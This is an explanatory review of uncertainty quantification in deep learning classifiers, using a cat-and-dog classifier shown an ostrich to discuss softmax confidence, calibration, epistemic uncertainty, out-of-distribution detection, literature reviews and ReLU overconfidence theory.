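# Uncertainty in deep learning: the focus on classification, and how models respond to classes they were never trained on

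## A cat-and-dog classifier shown an ostrich: background and terms

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning is the study of methods for measuring how far a user can trust a neural network's prediction. Much of the work concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or assign a scan one of several diagnoses. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give the usual motive in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Someone who receives a wrong class reported with 95% confidence may well not question it, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives them a chance to step in before anyone acts on the prediction.

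A classifier can give a wrong answer because the picture is hard, such as a small dog in bad light, or because the picture shows something outside its list of classes, so that every available answer is wrong. Yarin Gal, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge, described an example of the second case in July 2015. Someone who has learnt from pictures of cats and dogs should label a new cat photo with rather high confidence. If the same person is shown an ostrich and must answer "cat" or "dog", their confidence should be very low.

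Gal soon changed the animals in the example. *What my deep model doesn't know*, a conference poster with his supervisor Zoubin Ghahramani, describes a model that recognises dog breeds and is given a picture of a cat. His doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), sets this example on a website where people upload pictures of their dogs. It also adds two more serious cases, a diagnostic system that receives an MRI scan with structures absent from its training data and a self-driving car in a kind of scene it wasn't trained on.

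In 2015 Gal wanted the classifier to have low confidence when shown an ostrich. His 2016 thesis suggests that the website might still return a breed, but also report that the photo lies outside the data the model learnt from. These are different requirements. An answer of 50% cat and 50% dog is right for a blurred photo of an animal that is certainly one or the other, but if an ostrich gets the same answer, a reader cannot tell the two cases apart. It is not obvious that one number can show both whether a photo is ambiguous and whether it lies outside the training data, and the way an ordinary classifier works gives some reason to doubt it.

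### From a picture to a probability

An image classifier is a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer linearly and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The outputs of the last of these layers are the input's features. A final linear step turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019, *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*).

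Suppose the ostrich produces a logit of 0.5 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog". (The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is unusual.) Then

p(dog) = e^3.0 / (e^0.5 + e^3.0) = 20.09 / 21.73 ≈ 0.92

and the classifier outputs "dog" at about 92%. Now subtract 10 from both logits, which gives −9.5 and −7.0. Both exponentials shrink by a factor of about 22,000, and so does their sum. The factor cancels, and the answer is still "dog" at 92%. Adding 10 to both, for logits of 10.5 and 13.0, makes no difference either. With two classes the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, here 2.5.

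*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The probabilities from a classifier with M classes therefore have only M − 1 degrees of freedom, and the logits can't be recovered from them. If we treat the exponential of each logit as the amount of evidence for that class, softmax keeps each class's share of the evidence but discards the total. A sharp photo of a dog might yield a great deal of evidence for "dog" and a fair amount for "cat", while the ostrich might yield almost none for either. If the ratio of dog evidence to cat evidence is the same for both images, both get the same 92% probability of "dog".

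The total can still be computed from the logits before the softmax step. Grathwohl and colleagues propose to read it as a measure, up to an unknown constant, of how probable the input itself is, regardless of its class. They take the logarithm of this sum of exponentials (3.08 for the ostrich above, −6.92 after the subtraction) and call its negative the energy of the input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the total. For the ostrich this is 3.00 − 3.08 = −0.08, and *e* to the power −0.08 is 0.92 again. The highest softmax probability is therefore the reciprocal of the total after all the logits are shifted so that the largest is zero.

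The total does not necessarily detect ostriches. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct label, so it too stays the same when all the logits for a picture shift by the same amount, and it does not directly fix the total. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to raise the total for familiar inputs, because each step pushes up the logit of the correct class and that class dominates the sum. Their argument applies to pictures in the training set and does not establish how large the total will be for an ostrich.

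The probabilities must also sum to one, however the model was trained, so the highest is at least 50% with two classes and at least 1/K with K classes. Whatever its logits, the classifier can't give both "cat" and "dog" a low probability. Gal reasonably complains that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence. Most of the literature still uses "confidence" to mean the highest softmax probability, and in that sense the classifier has 92% confidence that the ostrich is a dog.

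### Calibration

One might blame the 92% on poor calibration and expect better tuning to lower it. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. To check this, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

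A cat-and-dog classifier with no calibration error is right on 920 of every 1,000 cat and dog photos that it labels with 92% confidence. This guarantees nothing about its confidence on photos of ostriches, because calibration is defined over a population of inputs, here photos of cats and dogs. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) makes the general point in the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that good calibration on one dataset does not guarantee good calibration on another, especially one far from the training distribution.

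A cat-and-dog classifier cannot be calibrated on an unseen class such as ostriches. Both of its labels are wrong, so its accuracy on ostriches is zero, but its confidence is always at least 50%. Its calibration error on ostriches alone is therefore at least 50 percentage points, even if it answers 50/50 each time, as Gal asked in 2015.

Calibrating on a mixture of pets and ostriches would not help the classifier tell them apart. Suppose it sees 900 pets and 100 ostriches and gives every prediction 92% confidence. It gets 828 of the 1,000 right, so lowering the confidence to 83% makes it match the accuracy again. But a dog and an ostrich still get the same confidence, and the adjustment works only for that mixture, so it would fail if the number of ostriches doubled. Calibration concerns averages over a group of predictions and does not test whether a particular input belongs to the group.

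### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The other common reply is that confidence combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for a dice player) comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A photo at dusk may show a silhouette that fits a cat as well as a small dog, and training on more such photos would not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge), the kind the ostrich calls for, comes from what the model has not learnt. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set with 100 dogs and a single cat. A model trained on it does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would fix this.

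Many authors call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible. Gal avoids those words because more precise measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too; a better camera would resolve the silhouette. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and treat the division as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the features chosen.

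Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more than one model. In the Bayesian view, many settings of the network's weights are plausible given the training data, and a prediction should average over them. In practice, researchers train several networks from different random starting points (an ensemble) or run one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Either method produces a few members, each with its own probabilities for the same picture.

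The usual summary of such a set relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in units of bits. It is zero when one class has probability 1, and for two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50/50. The split then runs as follows:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average of the members' entropies + mutual information

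*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains the usual interpretation of the two terms on the right. The average of the members' entropies represents the aleatoric part because it is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if one knew the correct parameters. The mutual information represents the epistemic part because it is the amount one would expect to learn about the parameters from seeing the label. It is zero when the label and the parameters are independent. Gal traces this way of computing it to 2011 work by Houlsby and colleagues on active learning, where a model selects which examples a human should label next.

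If one member gives a picture 90% dog and 10% cat, and another gives it 10% dog and 90% cat, their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both members give 90% dog, their average is also 90/10, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part is zero. The table shows these two cases alongside three extreme ones that Gal uses to build intuition.

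| Dog probability from the two members | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The 50/50 and 100/0 rows have the same total, but the members agree that the picture is ambiguous in the first and contradict each other in the second. The split captures this difference, so it can separate the blurred pet from the ostrich if the ostrich makes the members disagree.

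The epistemic part measures only disagreement among the members. Suppose both networks give the ostrich 92% dog, which is quite possible, since they learnt from the same pictures. The total entropy is then about 0.4 bits and the epistemic part is zero, so all the uncertainty is classed as aleatoric, or noise in the data, even though neither network has ever seen an ostrich.

In the textbook account, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that with infinite data the distribution over weights concentrates and the uncertainty vanishes. But unlimited pictures of cats and dogs contain no information about ostriches. If they nevertheless determine the weights, the ensemble members will agree on ostriches too, and the measured uncertainty will disappear even though the models have learnt nothing about ostriches. Alternatively, flexible networks may be able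 to agree on every cat and dog and still differ on other inputs, in which case some disagreement would remain. The definition does not settle which of these happens. The subtitle of *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also raises the question of whether entropy and mutual information are the right quantities to use.

### Unseen classes and other departures from the training data

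Researchers call an input in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. OOD covers at least two problems that need opposite remedies, so the ostrich can't keep standing for everything unfamiliar, as it has so far.

Test inputs can differ from training data in two ways. The first is the unseen class, also called semantic shift, which *Skeleton-OOD* (2024), a paper on detecting unfamiliar human actions, gives its standard definition as test samples from categories that did not occur in training. The second is covariate shift, in which the look of the inputs changes but their correct labels do not. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a model that learns from photographs of dogs and is then tested on drawings of dogs. Ideally, the model would still label the drawings "dog". A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for an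 ostrich, so answering "dog" more consistently would be no improvement. Usage varies, however. Valdenegro-Toro also calls covariate shift "feature shift", and his definition of it allows for new classes, which blurs the distinction.

Whether a class is unseen depends on the list of labels as much as on the picture. Suppose a photo shows a breed of dog that was missing from the training data. "Dog" is still the correct label for the cat-and-dog classifier to give, even if the dog looks odd, but the photo belongs to an unseen class for the breed website, whose labels are breeds.

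Unseen classes also differ in how much they resemble the seen ones. Near-OOD inputs are similar to the training data and easy to confuse with it, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it. For a cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf would be near, an ostrich much farther, and a page of handwriting farther still. Gal's two examples also differ in this way, because a cat is much closer to the dog breeds than an ostrich is to cats and dogs. In benchmarks, researchers separate near from far by convention. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, they usually count the similar photos of CIFAR-100 as near and the handwritten digits of MNIST as far. Valdenegro-Toro describes the difference as distance in feature space, which would make near and far matters of degree that depend partly on which network computes the features.

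### Rejecting the ostrich, and measuring how well

Ordinary training relies on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs operates as if no other classes existed. Open-set recognition drops this assumption, so the model must still tell cats from dogs but must also mark an input from any other class as unknown. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is less demanding in one way, since it only requires deciding whether an input is inside or outside the training distribution. A detector computes a score for each input, such as the confidence, entropy, energy, or disagreement within an ensemble, and compares it with a threshold.

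A third class, "neither", could be trained on pictures of other things, but those pictures could never cover everything that is neither a cat nor a dog. Valdenegro-Toro considers a similar idea, an extra output trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar data, and recommends it only when one knows in advance what the unfamiliar data will be. A detector trained to reject ostriches and houses may still accept a fox as familiar.

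Researchers mostly evaluate such scores with two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as more foreign than a random in-distribution one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. FPR@95, a false positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

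Neither number depends on how common pictures from untrained classes are, although their frequency will matter to a user. Suppose a detector with an FPR@95 of 30% receives pictures of 1,000 pets and 10 ostriches. It rejects 7 of the ostriches and accepts 3. It also rejects 50 of the pets, so 50 of the 57 rejected pictures show a cat or a dog.

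## What reviews of the literature show about the focus on classification

Neural networks perform other tasks besides classification. In regression, a network predicts a number on a continuous scale, such as a dog's weight or the distance to a car. In segmentation, it outlines objects in an image by assigning each pixel a class, such as "tumour" or "healthy tissue". Researchers often remark that work on uncertainty has concentrated on classification. We can roughly check this using systematic reviews, which are compiled by searching databases with fixed terms and sorting the papers that meet stated criteria, but the reviews with usable counts come from medicine.

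### Counts by task

De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, reviewed 53 papers on signals recorded from the body, mainly from the brain, heart and muscles. They report that most of the papers address classification, such as detecting an irregular heartbeat or scoring the stages of sleep, and that only a few address regression. They don't give an exact split, but they cite four regression papers, two of which predict the torque at a knee joint. They also describe three other papers with continuous outputs. One removes noise from brain recordings, one reconstructs a heart trace from a different kind of measurement, and one locates the sources of brain activity. At least seven of the 53 papers, or 13%, therefore have continuous outputs.

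The search may have missed some regression work because its terms for uncertainty included "uncertainty estimation" and "epistemic uncertainty" but not "prediction interval", a common name for a range that should contain a predicted number. De Jong and colleagues mention several papers on conformal prediction that the search did not find, including one on exoskeleton control. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The 13% figure is therefore rough and probably low.

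A larger review, *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), covers 130 papers on medical images published between 2015 and June 2022. It included only papers on classification and segmentation, so it provides no evidence about regression. Based on the applications listed in the appendix, about 85 of the papers are on segmentation, about 43 are on classification or detection, and two are on both. An earlier review, which Lambert and colleagues set out to extend, covered 22 papers, all on medical image classification.

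Whether the 130 papers support the claim depends on how broadly classification is defined. Lambert and colleagues explain that a segmentation network applies softmax at every pixel and picks the class with the highest probability. If that counts as classification, all 130 papers concern it, but only because the selection criteria excluded everything else. About a third of the papers concern classification in the everyday sense of assigning one label to each image.

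*Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications* (Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues, 2024) is a fairer test because it did not restrict the task. The reviewers screened about 6,000 records and kept 56 articles. Half concern contouring, which means drawing outlines around tumours and organs and is a form of segmentation. Another 13% concern image synthesis, where the output is a whole picture made of continuous values. The rest include work on motion tracking, image registration, tumour growth and radiation dose planning. The reviewers were surprised to find so few papers on dose planning. Lymph node classification is only one of the ten application areas.

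The mix of tasks in these reviews seems to follow the work of each specialty. Classification dominates in cardiology and sleep medicine, where specialists assign labels to recordings, while radiotherapists draw outlines and plan doses. Only six of the 56 radiotherapy articles had appeared in any of five earlier reviews of uncertainty methods in medicine, which shows how much a count depends on where reviewers search. These reviews do not establish the mix of tasks in deep learning as a whole, where most of the methods originate.

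The same reviews also show that medical researchers rarely test their uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution inputs. In Lambert and colleagues' review, seven of the 130 papers (about 5%) do so, while 29 check whether accuracy improves once the most uncertain cases are set aside, and 22 measure calibration. Probably fewer than seven test on unseen classes, since an out-of-distribution image in a hospital may show a familiar disease imaged by an unfamiliar scanner. Wahid and colleagues found only a few studies of out-of-distribution detection, whereas 60% of reported applications were for flagging wrong predictions. De Jong and colleagues describe existing work on distribution shift in biosignals as limited to simulated disturbances and say that no effective detection method has been established. One paper in their review lists handling unknown classes among three things that clinicians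 need from such systems.

### What authors say about the focus

Outside medicine, the evidence consists mostly of remarks in introductions. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) states that much of the work on uncertainty concerns classification, although many practical applications rely on regression. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) says that recent advances in theory "were focused on classification". *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) also says that regression uncertainty has had relatively little attention.

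All three papers then offer something for regression: a comparison of metrics, a theoretical framework and a new measure of uncertainty. The researchers therefore had a motive to describe the area as neglected, since a gap in the literature is the standard justification for a new paper. That doesn't make their remarks false, but the review by De Jong and colleagues is better evidence, because they had no regression method to promote and reached the same view of biosignals after reading the papers, although reviews also often end with a list of gaps.

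These remarks describe a shortage of theory and evaluation for regression, not of methods. Fishkov and colleagues are discussing theory built on proper scoring rules, which grade a probabilistic forecast so that the forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* makes its complaint about studies of how well uncertainty measures perform, and acknowledges in the same passage that many authors have built frameworks for representing uncertainty in regression.

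Surveys of uncertainty methods differ in scope, so a reader's impression of the field depends on which one they start with. Gillis and Trappenberg state that their survey focuses on classification and covers regression only where the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differs. They also mention an earlier survey devoted to classification. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, define the learning problem for both classification and regression from the start, and discuss river flow and hurricane tracks among the applications. They leave structured outputs, such as maps that change over time, to future research. Segmentation has its own surveys, such as *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, which excludes classification studies that have no segmentation component.

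### Proposed causes

The most direct explanation authors give for the focus on classification is that classifiers produce probabilities by default. Yu, in *Uncertainty quantification for vision regression tasks*, attributes the smaller attention to regression partly to the more standardised output of classifiers and partly to the importance of classification. De Jong and colleagues explain that a standard classifier ends in softmax, so its output already expresses some uncertainty, though only the aleatoric kind, while a standard regression network returns a single number. For example, a network that estimates a dog's weight from a photo might output "20 kg" without indicating whether the dog could as easily weigh 30 kg.

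One can still measure the network's average error on test photos and attach it to every prediction, but then a sharp photo and a blurred one get the same margin. To obtain a margin for each photo, researchers usually give the network a second output, the variance σ², alongside the predicted value μ. They train both outputs on the loss

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true value. Suppose the network predicts 20 kg and the dog weighs 26 kg. With σ = 2 kg the loss is 0.69 + 4.5 = 5.19, because the network was wrong by three times its stated margin. With σ = 20 kg the second term almost vanishes but the first grows, and the loss is 3.04. The lowest loss, 2.29, comes at σ = 6 kg, exactly the size of the error. Over many photos, training therefore pushes σ towards the typical error for photos of that kind.

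Predicting a variance alongside the mean in regression requires only one extra output and a different loss, which is hardly an obstacle. Ensembles work for regression too. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues train five such networks and combine their means and variances. The convenience of softmax may explain why researchers use a classifier to try out an idea, but it can't explain a lasting neglect of regression. Softmax probabilities can also mislead when the input belongs to a class the model was never trained on, as when the ostrich was given a 92% probability of being a dog.

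As a second cause, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues propose that researchers know better how to evaluate uncertainty in classification than in regression. Calibration illustrates this. Checking a classifier's calibration requires knowing how often it is right, but a regression network that predicts dogs' weights is almost never exactly right, so its calibration can't be checked this way. Researchers instead have the network predict a distribution of weights for each dog and check the percentiles. The true weight should fall below the predicted 90th percentile for 90% of the dogs, below the 50th for half of them, and so on.

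Other regression metrics are less settled. The area under the sparsification error, for example, is based on how fast the average error falls as the most uncertain predictions are discarded. Researchers had used it since 2018, but Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues believe they were the first to write down a formula for it. They also advise against another metric in current use, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error.

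De Jong and colleagues partly disagree. They find the classification literature more conflicted than the regression literature about which number to extract from the model as the uncertainty estimate, a choice that comes before any evaluation. Classification papers use the highest probability, the entropy, the mutual information, the variance of the probabilities or one of several ad hoc measures, often without giving a reason. Nearly all regression papers use the variance. So although classification is ahead of regression in evaluating uncertainty estimates, its researchers agree less on what the estimate should be. This disagreement may even have added to the number of classification papers, since each disputed measure gives researchers a reason to run another comparison.

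The third explanation is historical. According to de Jong and colleagues, most uncertainty methods come from computer vision, so they suit the models that do well there. This accounts for why neural networks dominate the 53 biosignal papers, even though simpler models often suit the small datasets in that area better. But computer vision also includes regression tasks, such as estimating depth from a photograph or the motion of each pixel between two video frames, and the sparsification metric came from work on such motion. If computer vision led the field to focus on classification, the reason was probably its most popular test datasets, small labelled collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, rather than its problems in general.

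Labelled collections also make it easy to produce inputs from unseen classes, which is the fourth explanation. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical benchmark that needs no new data. The researcher trains a classifier on six of the ten digits in MNIST and treats the other four as unknown. The unseen classes can also come from a different dataset. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) compares handwritten digits with the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and the photos of CIFAR-10 with the street-view house numbers of SVHN. Regression has no equally simple method, because there are no classes to leave out. Researchers can leave out a range of inputs, as Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues do with part of a curve, but they have to decide which range matters.

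Lambert and colleagues suspect, in contrast, that medical researchers rarely test on out-of-distribution images because relevant ones are hard to gather. Both explanations can be right, since unseen classes are easy to find if any unrelated image will do, but hard to find if they must be the rare diseases and faulty scans that a hospital would see. Lambert and colleagues suggest borrowing a second dataset as a simple remedy. This would make the test easier to run but somewhat less realistic, and such easier tests may not measure what they should.

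The only support for these four causes is authors' remarks and plausibility, and the history of the subject fits them only loosely. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues point out that engineers handled uncertainty about continuous quantities long before deep learning, for example with the Kalman filter of 1960, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements and tracks its own margin of error. Even Gal's work of 2015, the source of the ostrich example, began with regression curves, so one of the best-known methods for classifiers was first demonstrated on a task that the field supposedly overlooked. It seems more likely that classification became the easiest place to compare methods than that anyone thought regression unimportant.

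### The literature on unseen classes

Reviews give much less support to the claim that unseen classes are poorly studied. Yang and colleagues date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017 and describe a "plethora of methods" developed since. They state that new classes are the field's main focus. Researchers more often use covariate shift, where the labels stay valid, to test whether a model can still answer correctly.

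Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs also began before the term "out-of-distribution detection" and covers more than that term does. Yang and colleagues bring together five lines of research with the same general aim, and the table gives a simplified definition of each.

| Line of research | What it tries to detect | Must it also tell the familiar classes apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Departures from a defined normality, in appearance or in class | No |
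| Novelty detection | Classes absent from training, often as material for further learning | No |
| Open-set recognition | Classes absent from training | Yes |
| OOD detection | Inputs from another distribution, above all new classes | Usually |
| Outlier detection | Items unlike the majority of a collection that is available all at once | No |

The differences between anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition can be slight. A factory camera that checks one product for scratches performs anomaly detection, because everything acceptable counts as a single normal class. A classifier trained on six digits performs novelty detection if it only has to flag the other four digits, and open-set recognition if it must also classify the original six correctly. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as generally interchangeable.

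Yet the groups studying these problems worked largely independently despite the shared concepts, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and Hendrycks, 2021) also found. That survey and the one by Yang and colleagues both appeared in October 2021, and Salehi and colleagues knew of no earlier comprehensive survey of OOD detection. Since then, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) has applied the five-problem scheme to models trained on images together with text. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) is another general survey, and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) covers a specialised branch. The publication of this many surveys in under four years shows that researchers have not ignored the topic, but it doesn't show how well the methods work.

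Only seven of 130 medical imaging papers test OOD detection, even though it is a large topic. This is partly because much of the work goes by a different name. He et al. treat OOD detection as one of several uses of uncertainty estimates, but many detectors rely on distances or densities and are not meant to quantify the uncertainty of a prediction. A review that searches for "uncertainty" will miss many of them. Lambert et al. likewise call OOD detection a very active topic that is not specific to uncertainty research, and note that medical imaging still rarely exploits it. OOD detection is therefore neglected in some applied fields, but not in machine learning in general.

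### Three separate gaps

The complaint that research has focused on classification and overlooked the ostrich runs together three shortages, and the evidence for each is different.

There is less theory and less agreement on evaluation for tasks other than classification. Statements by researchers and the biosignal review both support this for regression. Segmentation is an exception, at least in medicine, where more papers study uncertainty in segmentation than in whole-image classification.

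The large literature on inputs from unseen classes is mostly about classifiers, since a class can only be missing where there is a list of classes. In regression, a network trained to estimate the weight of cats and dogs will probably be badly wrong about a photo of an ostrich, but it could still output the correct weight, perhaps 110 kg, whereas a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" has no correct answer available. Results on unfamiliar inputs in regression therefore can't simply be applied to unseen classes in classification, or the reverse.

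There is little explanation of what a model does with an unseen class, as opposed to how to detect one, because of how the detection literature frames its task. Yang and colleagues trace OOD detection to the finding that networks are often overconfident on inputs from other classes, and they note that some authors in open-set recognition called this "arrogance". But the definition that grew out of this finding says that the model should make no prediction for such inputs, so the label it would have given no longer matters, and the usual metrics leave it out.

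Yang and colleagues sort detection methods by whether they rely on a classifier, a density or a distance. That order is natural for someone choosing a detector, but it gives little help in explaining which labels a network assigns to classes it was never trained on. Suppose one network labels every ostrich a dog and another labels half of them cats. If their scores separate ostriches from pets equally well, both get the same AUROC. A researcher who wants to know why the first network labels ostriches as dogs, or whether a third network trained on the same photos would too, has to look at the labels and the features themselves.

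## Theory: what a classifier can say about inputs unlike its training data

Some of what a network does with unfamiliar inputs follows from the way its layers compute, so researchers can work it out without testing the network on such inputs. The firmest results of this kind concern inputs very far from the training data, where a typical classifier becomes more confident rather than less.

### Confidence far from the training data

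Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the non-linear step between layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if we multiply almost any input x by a growing factor α, a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident, with the softmax probability of some class tending to 1.

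The proof relies on a ReLU network being piecewise linear. Each unit is either on, when it passes its input along unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the logits are given by one linear formula, Vx + a, for some matrix V and constant vector a. The on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own formula. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

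As α grows, the input moves outwards in a straight line, so it can't leave a region and later return to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising logit and the rest keeps growing, so softmax gives that class a probability that approaches 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the fastest rate. That requires either an unlucky direction or a region where two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues call hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

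With two classes, a logit gap of g gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^−g), so a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the constants a are zero in that region, tripling the input triples the gap to 6 and raises the confidence to 99.8%.

The theorem guarantees high confidence once α is large enough, but the constants can make confidence fall before it rises and can change the predicted label. Suppose the gap in favour of "dog" is 3 − α. At α = 1 the gap is 2, which means 88% "dog". At α = 3 it is zero, and the classifier is at 50/50. At α = 10 it is −7, which means 99.9% "cat".

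Temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, does not prevent this. It divides the logits by a constant that the researcher tunes on familiar data. Dividing by 3 reduces the gap of 6 to 2, but tripling the input once more brings the gap back to 6.

Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which behave better. Their logits are sums of terms that shrink as the input moves away from each training point. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K.

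To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors and looked for the smallest that made a trained network 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They therefore clipped the enlarged noise to that range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. But these images are odd; at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so the image is mostly white.

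*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) shows that subtler measures than the highest probability can have the same problem. It studies four measures: the highest probability, the entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across the members of an ensemble, and the mutual information. The analysis enlarges one feature of the input instead of all of them, as might happen when a single laboratory value in a patient's record is far out of range. As that feature grows, all four measures settle at a fixed value, provided that every logit of every member still depends on every feature in the outermost region.

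Uncertainty that settles at a fixed value can still be high. In a two-network ensemble, the mutual information settles at 0 if both members become certain of "dog", but at its maximum if they become certain of different classes. The theorem thus rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but it does not show that uncertainty far away matches uncertainty on familiar data, which would make a detector fail. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these measures cannot detect OOD inputs reliably, but they base that last step on earlier experiments and on plots of a two-dimensional toy dataset. In those plots, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity among its members showed much less of the constant certainty that extended outward indefinitely in the other models.

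The Bayesian reply blames the use of a single setting of the weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, took a trained two-class network, placed a Gaussian distribution around its weights and averaged the predictions. To a good approximation, this replaces the logit gap m with

z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

where v is the variance of the gap across the plausible weights. Far from the data m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α². The numerator and the denominator then grow at the same rate, so z levels off and the confidence has a ceiling below 100%.

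If the gap is again 2 and the variance is 1, the confidence is 84% instead of 88%. Tripling the input raises the gap to 6 and the variance to 9, which gives a confidence of 94%, and scaling the input further never raises it above 96%. A wider Gaussian lowers this ceiling, but it may also lower confidence on inputs where high confidence is justified. If the variance starts at 16, the ceiling is 69% and the confidence on the original input is only 68%.

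Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough to give such a ceiling, so the method takes little compute. Under the same approximation, averaging over the weights never moves an input's predicted probability across 50%, so a network that labels the ostrich "dog" will still do so, but with less confidence.

In two-class experiments on noise images enlarged 100 times, average confidence fell from 98.8–100% to 50.6–67.5%. It also fell on familiar images, for example from 96.3% to 76.4% on a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The theory does not cover more than two classes, and results with more classes varied. For CIFAR-10 networks and noise enlarged 2,000 times, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 1.00. For MNIST networks it reached only 0.10, although a more computationally demanding version covering all layers reached 0.97.

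The gains were far smaller on ordinary images from other datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 on SVHN and from 0.919 to 0.927 on the scene photographs of LSUN. Kristiadi and colleagues had also used noise images to choose the width of the Gaussian, which favoured the kind of unfamiliar input on which the method did best.

A 96% limit on confidence is still too high for an input that resembles nothing in the training data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, adds infinitely many ReLU features to the model, so the variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The denominator of z then outgrows the numerator, and confidence falls to its minimum far from the training data.

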